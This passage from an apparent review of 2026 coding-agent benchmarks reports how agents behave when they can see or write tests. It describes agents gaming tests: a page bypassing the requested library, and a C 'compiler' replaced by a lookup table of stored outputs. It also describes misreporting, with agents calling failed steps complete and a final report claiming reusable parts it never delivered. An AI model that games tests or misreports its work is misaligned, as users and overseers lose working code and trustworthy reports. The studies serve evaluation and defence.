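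Agents tended to add code to the large function. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly because it handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical blocks of code.

None of the 15 models got through a whole problem without failing a test. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). This standard is strict because tests from earlier checkpoints run again at each later one, so a mistake the agent never corrects can fail every checkpoint that follows. GPT-5.5 passed 55 checkpoints if only the new tests count, and 131 if only the tests of explicitly described behaviour count.

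The table compares successive models from two companies with 473 Python projects on GitHub, ranging from hobby programs to major frameworks. The second GPT-5.5 row is from a run whose instructions listed kinds of wordy and over-engineered code to avoid.

| Source of the code | Checkpoints with every test passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
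| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid such code | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 473 human projects | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

OpenAI's models wrote tidier code with each release, while Anthropic's wrote slightly less tidy code. Better models don't automatically write tidier code, though they seem able to. With the extra instructions, GPT-5.5's code was less eroded than the average human project and almost as concise. But it passed every test at 18 checkpoints, down from 29 without the instructions, a difference that could be chance. With the instructions, GPT-5.3 Codex passed every test at no fewer checkpoints than before, and GPT-5.4 at three fewer.

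Orlanski and colleagues emphasise that better instructions improve the starting point but hardly slow the decline. Erosion in the agents' code rose by 0.026 per checkpoint, about five times the rise between sampled commits in the human projects. The two rates aren't really comparable, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a young program, while a commit may change a single line of an old one. The share of human projects in which erosion rose, only 53%, is more informative. Human developers evidently clean up code as well as add it, and the agents in the main experiment weren't instructed to clean up.

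The study does not show whether erosion makes the next change harder, which a maintainer would want to know. As the problems progressed, the pass rate on explicitly described behaviour fell from 64.6% to 35.5% and the cost per checkpoint roughly doubled. Eroded code may be responsible, but later features may also be harder to build. To separate these effects, researchers could give an agent the same late checkpoint twice, once with eroded code and once with a clean program that does the same things.

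### Requirements that colleagues know

SusVibes and SlopCodeBench give the agent a written request. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes a benchmark in which much of the request is missing. Its 101 assignments each come from a different software project. The agent starts with a short handoff note and works in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only certain things. It has to work out the requirements from these colleagues and the company's records, resolve contradictions and write the code, which hidden tests then check. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the note averages a little over 200 words and that the crucial requirements are spread over an average of six colleagues.

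The two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but completed only 8 and 7 assignments, respectively. The other nine models completed between 0% and 1% of the assignments, according to the Russian news item *В бенчмарке SWE-CoWork агенты не смогли выполнить и 8% реальных задач* (2026).

Much of the difference between 63% and 8% comes from the scoring, because an assignment counts as complete only if it meets every requirement. If every assignment had six requirements and the agent had an independent 63% chance of meeting each one, it would complete about 6% of the assignments (0.63⁶). If its failures were concentrated in fewer assignments, it could complete up to 63% of them with the same average. The 8% completion rate means that the agent failed at least one requirement in almost every assignment.

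The same effect appears in a benchmark from the payments company Stripe. Agents scored 78.1% on average, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check (Faisal, 2026, *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*). Five independent checks, each with a 78.1% chance of passing, would all pass about 29.1% of the time.

All-or-nothing scores can also stay low for a long time as agents improve, then rise quickly. If each assignment has six independent requirements, an agent that meets each one 80% of the time completes 26% of its assignments, and one that meets each 95% of the time completes 74%. A score of 8% may therefore be closer to a good result than it looks.

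In one of Xuan's experiments, GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests when they received the complete requirements at the start. By the independence calculation, Astra's rate of completed assignments should have risen from about 6% to 24%, but neither model's completion rate changed. Most assignments probably contained some other obstacle as well, such as a part that the agent could not build or did not check, so supplying the missing information was not enough to complete them.

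Some of the failures look more like poor organisation than a lack of programming skill. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right person but obtained only 64% of the requirements colleagues held. When a colleague promised to answer later, agents often did not ask again. Of the requirements agents reported as complete, 31% failed their tests.

The low completion rate matters more or less depending on whether someone checks the work. If a person checks and finishes everything, an assignment that is two-thirds done may save a lot of time. But the agents' reports don't reliably show what is missing. A colleague who receives a list of six requirements reported as finished should expect about two of them not to work, and would have to test all six to find out which. If nobody checks the work, the completion rate is the more useful figure.

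SWE-CoWork is too new to show a trend. The strongest models did much better than the rest, which suggests that general model improvements help, but all the results come from one simulated company. Real colleagues might volunteer information that the simulated ones share only when asked, or they might be harder to reach.

### Which requirements resist testing

None of these benchmarks needed a person to judge each solution. Supporters of automatic scores can fairly say that earlier tests left out security, tidiness and scattered requirements only because nobody had included them.

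But for each of these benchmarks, someone had to know what to look for. Every SusVibes task relies on a vulnerability that somebody had already found, fixed and written a test for. SlopCodeBench bases its 137 patterns on wasteful code its researchers had observed and on common advice about bad habits. In SWE-CoWork, the benchmark's designers put every requirement that the tests check somewhere in the simulated company.

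This makes it much easier to test a model than to test a particular piece of its code. A company that asks an agent for a new feature has no past fix to take security tests from. The company can learn from SusVibes that a large share of the working code for risky features will be vulnerable, which helps it decide how much review to pay for. It needs a reviewer or a scanner to find out which features are vulnerable, and both raise false alarms.

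Ordinary tests can check some security requirements. For example, a developer who knows that a password check must take the same time for every account can measure the time. However, no finite set of tests can confirm that code contains no vulnerability, because that requirement covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* adds that agents don't reliably apply security rules to new code as a project grows. A team can reduce that problem by turning each known rule into a permanent test.

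Ease of maintenance is harder to test because it depends on changes that nobody has requested yet. Erosion is only a proxy for it. An agent could split a function with a complexity of 12 into two with complexities of 7 and 6, and neither would count in the numerator, even if the code became harder to follow. Orlanski and colleagues hid the scores from the agents, but a company that used them as a target should expect this kind of adjustment. Requesting another feature and measuring the work it takes is closer to what a maintainer needs, although it covers only that feature.

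The hardest requirements to test are the ones nobody has stated. In SWE-CoWork, an agent can in principle find out everything it needs by asking the right person. In a real company, people often realise what they wanted only when they are shown something different. Similarly, METR's maintainers sometimes rejected working changes because of the quality of the code. The team can often write a test or checklist item for such an objection, but only after the agent has written the code and a reviewer has explained the problem.

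## What happens when the coding agent can see or write the tests?

The agents in SWE-bench and SlopCodeBench never see the tests that grade them. In ordinary work, developers usually let an agent run the project's tests and write its own, because it can use failing tests to find what to fix. If Goodhart's law applies here, a test score should become a worse measure of code quality once the agent works towards it. Several studies from 2026 looked for this effect.

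### Rebuilding a library with and without test results

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) describes an experiment at Microsoft that varied only an agent's instructions and its access to test results. The agent had to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components, in the web framework Angular. The original uses a different framework, React. The instructions asked for a library of reusable parts that developers could build into their own pages, and ruled out "monolithic demos". The agent could read the original's source code, about 5,800 lines, which showed exactly how the table should behave.

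The researchers wrote 222 tests that operate the table in a browser, for example by clicking a column heading and checking the order of the rows. The original passes all of them. A library does nothing until a page uses it, so the tests had to run on a demonstration page. Agents with access to the tests built that page themselves.

The two agents were GitHub's Copilot CLI running Claude Opus 4.7 and the same program running GPT-5.5. Each did the task three times under each of three conditions, which makes 18 runs:

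- **No access.** The agent could not run the tests. Its instructions told it to check its work against the original.
- **Access with a warning.** The agent could run the tests as often as it liked. It saw each test's name and result but not its code. The instructions said to use the tests as an aid and not as the goal.
- **Access without the warning.** The instructions dropped the warning and some advice on how to work, and told the agent to fix whatever failed and run the tests again.

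The researchers also checked whether the page called the library's code or contained its own code for four features of each table: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation.

| Agent and condition | Tests passed, out of 222 | Parts the page handled itself, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, no access | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude, access with a warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
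| Claude, access without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5, no access | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5, access with a warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT-5.5, access without the warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

The agents delivered real but incomplete libraries when they had no access to the tests. With access, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. In the remaining run, GPT-5.5 never used the tests, finished in about nine minutes, and scored 161.

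In 7 of the 12 runs with access, the page contained its own code for at least one of the four parts, for a total of 20 parts. For 12 of these, the library had a version that the page never called, and for the other 8 it had no working version. One GPT-5.5 run scored 221 with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. The agent's final report listed sorting, selection and resizing among the reusable pieces it had delivered.

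### The disabling check

A script found the misplaced code by counting the page's calls to the library. Ma and colleagues then confirmed the result by experiment. For column resizing, they disabled the library function that changes a column's width and reran the 29 resizing tests. With one of Claude's libraries, 12 tests now failed, but with one of GPT-5.5's, all 29 still passed because the page had its own resizing code.

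They repeated this with all 12 unused parts, and no test result changed. Disabling three parts that the pages did use made between 7 and 15 tests fail each time. The method resembles mutation testing, an older technique in which testers deliberately break code to check whether the tests fail.

An unchanged score shows that the tests never depended on the disabled code, not that the code is faulty. The researchers scored the no-access libraries by writing a page for each one, but they didn't do this for the 12 unused parts. Some of those parts may work well, and the near-perfect scores are not evidence either way.

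### Did access to the tests cause the problem?

The agents without access did not build a demonstration page for the tests to use, so they could not have misplaced code there, which makes the zeros in their rows less impressive. Their scores also depend partly on the pages the researchers wrote for them, which were 1,240 to 3,392 lines long. One of these pages originally supplied some navigation behaviour that the library lacked, and correcting the page lowered the score from 170 to 148.

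Access to the tests also helped. When Claude had the tests and the warning, all three of its libraries passed every test, and the page used the library for all four parts. The best library without access passed 189. Claude also worked longer with the tests, spending 65 to 221 minutes on each run compared with 17 to 27 minutes without them, which probably explains some of the improvement. Presumably it kept working because of the test results.

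The warning may also have made bypassing less likely. The page bypassed the library in 2 of the 6 runs with the warning and 5 of the 6 without it. With so few runs, this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.24), and the two sets of instructions differed in other ways.

Some qualities that the tests didn't measure disappeared even in runs that still produced a library. The three libraries Claude built without access to the tests each had the file needed to publish an Angular library, and 10 or 11 files of Claude's own tests. None of its six runs with access had either. The theory of optimised proxies predicts this loss for whatever a score leaves out.

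This suite seems to have tested the wrong thing, as a defender of automatic scores could point out. It accepted any page that behaved correctly, although the customer had asked for a library. If the evaluators had written one fixed page that loads the agent's library, a run without a library would have failed. That would be a fairly easy repair. But the instructions had already asked plainly for reusable parts, and in most runs with access, GPT-5.5 ignored that request once the tests passed.

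The experiment covers one task and two agents, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behaviour is elsewhere. Even for this task and these agents, 7 of 12 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 85%.

### Visible features and held-out combinations

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Weco AI, measures the difference between a visible score and the finished program on many more tasks. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent writes a whole program from a specification. The programs range from a 1,500-line reader for the JSON data format to a 110,000-line operating system kernel.

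Each program has two sets of tests. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the agent can run them while it works. The held-out tests check the same features in combination. In the database task, for instance, one visible test joins two tables, another groups rows and a third filters the groups. A held-out test asks for a single query that does all three. The specification says that users will combine features, and a reference program passes both sets. The benchmark's main measure is

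gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

The researchers made about 2,000 runs with three coding agents and several models. Almost every combination of agent and model had a nearly perfect score on the visible tests, but scores on the held-out tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores tended to be larger for larger programs. A line fitted to the 90th percentile of the gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length, or about 50 points from the smallest task to the largest. The fit is loose (R² = 0.21), so program length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation and is a poor predictor of the gap on any single task.

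Weaker models, as ranked by the general-knowledge test MMLU, did about as well as stronger models on the visible tests but much worse on the held-out ones, so the gap between their two scores was larger. Stronger models had gaps too. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones with all three search methods the researchers tried.

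In these search methods, an agent repeatedly tries to improve its program, and two of the methods use the visible score to decide which version to keep. More rounds did not remove the gap between the visible and held-out scores, and in several settings it grew. The gap can grow even when a program improves on both scores. If the visible score rises from 60% to 90% and the held-out score from 40% to 60%, the gap grows from 20 points to 30.

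One run did get worse, in which Codex had to write a compiler for the programming language C. It had produced a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. In a later version, the agent compiled the visible test programs with GCC, an existing compiler, recorded what they printed, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The new "compiler" looked up each program it received and returned the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search method kept this version because its visible score was higher.

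In an earlier study by the same team, reprinted as an appendix, AI models rewrote small pieces of code for graphics processors, and the researchers measured the speed of each piece alone and of a full training run that used it. In 73.8% of cases, the piece ran faster but the training run did not. The gap between the two success rates widened from 26.4 percentage points after 10 rounds to 57.8 after 100. Here too, not every such case is a trick, since speeding up a piece that takes 1% of the training time can hardly change the total.

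### Is the gap "reward hacking"?

Reward hacking usually means raising a score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. *SpecBench* treats any positive gap as a sign of reward hacking, but an honest programmer who struggles to combine features would also produce a gap.

Suppose each feature works on its own, so that a program passes every visible test, and any two features work together with a fixed probability, independently of the rest. A test that combines three features involves three pairs, and a test that combines five involves ten. The gaps would be as follows:

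| Chance that two features work together | Tests of three features | Tests of five features |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 points | 65 points |
| 98% | 6 points | 18 points |

The less skilled programmer has larger gaps, and the gaps grow as more features interact. Both of the benchmark's main trends therefore appear without cheating. Weaker models also seem less likely to find clever exploits, so their larger gaps fit lower skill better than cheating.

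The researchers' inspection of the programs supports the same conclusion. Deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. More often, the agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't share the information they needed to work together. In one database program, the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The paper says that the agent is not deliberately hacking the reward in such cases, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of the gap.

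The researchers also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It had a gap of 14.5 points, which can't be a result of gaming the benchmark's visible tests, because its developers had never used them. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The compiler had been built against a suite of more than 900 valid programs, so nobody had checked whether it rejected invalid ones.

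Some researchers use "reward hacking" for any case in which optimising a score fails to improve the real goal, whatever the cause. The label is easier to defend under that definition. But the benchmark has no runs without the visible tests, like Microsoft's no-access runs, so its results can't show that those tests made the programs worse.

In one experiment, the researchers added tests of feature combinations to the visible set. In the database task, the gap between visible and held-out scores fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could combine the features once it had tests for doing so. However, that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth 9 points. The gap rose by 25 points in the C compiler task and barely changed in several others. In those tasks, a lack of ability is the more likely explanation.

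An operator should reject the program in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause. A better model may fix code that fails to combine features, but it may not stop an agent from looking up stored answers.

### Stopping when the visible tests pass

Agents can also use visible tests to decide when to stop. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark from the company Klavis AI, tested nine models on 69 long programming tasks. Each task has 5 to 15 steps, such as upgrading an interpreter from one version of a language to the next, and every step builds on the agent's own earlier code. Many steps come with some visible checks, but the grade depends on other tests, most of them hidden. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every step of a task in only 18.5% of its runs.

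Lack of time was rarely the reason, as only 12% of the failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. In 52% of the sampled final reports on failed steps, the agent called the step complete and mentioned no problem. Zeng and colleagues found that agents typically stop once the visible tests or their own tests pass. In one task, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program that lays out web pages. The program passed every visible test but got the sizes of floats (elements that text flows around) wrong. The visible set has 2 tests of float layout and the hidden set has 22.

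On average, an agent's report that it had completed a step was weak evidence that the step had succeeded. When an agent reported completion without naming any shortcoming, the step still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. The failure rate after such a report was 26% for Claude Opus 5.5 but 82% for Grok 4.7.

Agents that passed had usually checked their work against something independent. In a task on the encryption protocol TLS, one agent found an established suite of conformance tests called BoGo, ran it and fixed the bugs it revealed. Another tested only against one existing program and failed. The benchmark's own graders use BoGo among other suites, so the successful agent had in effect found a good part of the tests it would be graded on. Using BoGo still improved its code, because the suite is thorough enough that a program must be mostly correct to pass.

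When agents see very few test cases, their scores on visible and held-out cases can differ extremely. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other AI agents from written requirements. In the ten tasks that started from scratch, the coding agent could try its work on two visible cases and was scored on six held-out cases. Builds that scored 90 or more out of 100 on the visible cases averaged 9.9 on the held-out ones. Overfitting is only part of the explanation, because the held-out cases deliberately cover requirements that the visible ones leave out, and programs that failed to start or produced no usable output scored zero. Adding more visible cases changed the scores, but the held-out scores remained low.

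### Tests that the agent writes itself

When an agent has no tests for a new request, it usually writes some. If it has misunderstood the request, its tests are likely to contain the same misunderstanding. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) studied this at Amazon with 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. Ten agents handled the requests in order, with a new conversation for each request. Hidden tests graded the code after every request, but the agents never saw the results.

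The agents completed 95% of the requests when each started from correct code, but on average only 51% of the chains. Most of that drop is the same all-or-nothing effect as in SWE-CoWork. Twenty independent requests, each with a 95% chance of success, would all succeed about 36% of the time, and the agents got through a chain without a single miss or broken test in 39% of attempts. The 51% figure also counts chains that the agents had repaired by the end.

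The agents declared a request finished once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. After a mistake, the next request failed about twice as often as it did on working code. Some of those requests were harder, but the agents failed the same ones 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they worked on the human developers' code.

Asking another model to check the work hardly helped. Given equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the ten models judged 53% correctly. Seven accepted at least 77% of the wrong solutions, and the other three rejected at least 41% of the right ones.

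A very small amount of outside information did help. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent once that verification had failed and let it try once more. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. For two of the models, naming the failing tests once helped as much as repeating the bare message about three times. But the repairs also raised the share of chains in which some previously passing test failed by 3 to 9 points. The hidden tests that triggered the messages also produced the final score, so the gain may be smaller on behaviour those tests don't cover.

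Some of the mistakes may come from flaws in the benchmark. AI models wrote the requests from the hidden tests, and no person has reviewed them yet. In a trial before release, two models working separately solved 78% of the requests between them. The researchers rewrote some of the unsolved requests and kept the rest, which they judged hard but fair.

### A passing test and the wrong reason

*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) looks at why particular patches pass. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2, made 118 attempts to repair 31 known faults. In 33 attempts, the agent finished with a patch that passed both required tests. At least eight of these patches left or introduced a fault that further tests revealed. These eight patches cover only four issues, and some attempts produced identical patches, so they don't give a failure rate.

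The clearest case involves the web framework Django, whose commands write progress messages through a wrapper. Output systems may hold text back until a program calls a function named `flush`, but calling `flush` on Django's wrapper did nothing. Qwen left that function broken and instead made every write flush the output automatically. The official test writes a message, calls `flush`, writes another message and then checks whether the underlying output was ever flushed. Qwen's writes had flushed it, so the test passed.

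Qwen's patch failed when Gao cleared the record just before the call to `flush`. The patch also crashed on outputs that accept text but have no `flush` function, though these had worked before. Devstral repaired the function itself and passed all three tests.

In a separate experiment, Gao asked two models to read records of test runs and report what each run had shown. Gao requested 128 answers and received 122 verdicts, all of them correct. But 16 of those answers got facts about the run wrong and another 11 claimed more than the run had tested, so a grader that checked only the verdicts would have missed 27 faulty answers. Only 95 of the 128 requested answers had the facts right and stayed within what the test could show.

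### Designing tests for agents that can run them

A test with hidden code is still not held out if the agent can see its results. Microsoft's agents saw only test names and results, and they still reached 222. For an independent check, a team has to withhold some results until the agent has finished, and use new tests once those results have guided a repair.

Evaluators can also change the test data. While building their benchmark, Zeng and colleagues attacked their own graders. In an encryption task, one attack stored the answers to repeated inputs, which made a function appear 194 times faster, while the reference solution was 38 times faster. The grader now changes the input on every timed call. This change would also defeat a lookup table like the one in the C compiler task.

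The database example shows why some tests should combine features, but nobody can test every combination. Fifteen features form 105 pairs and 455 groups of three. It makes sense to start with the combinations that users need most, and to include invalid input, which the makers of the supervised C compiler overlooked.

Disabling code and rerunning the tests takes little effort once a test suite exists. If no test fails, either the program doesn't use that code or no test covers it, and a maintainer would want to know in either case. Undoing individual parts of a patch can reveal more. Gao did this with another Django repair, which had fixed one sorting fault and introduced another. Restoring a deleted line fixed the new fault but brought back the old one, so the patch needed a narrower change.

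None of this can show whether the agent left out code. To check for that, someone has to open the delivered files or use them as the customer would. In Microsoft's experiment, a developer who tried to install the library in an empty project would have noticed immediately that one run hadn't produced a library. A library with unused code would install normally, so the developer would have to build a page with it to see whether it worked.
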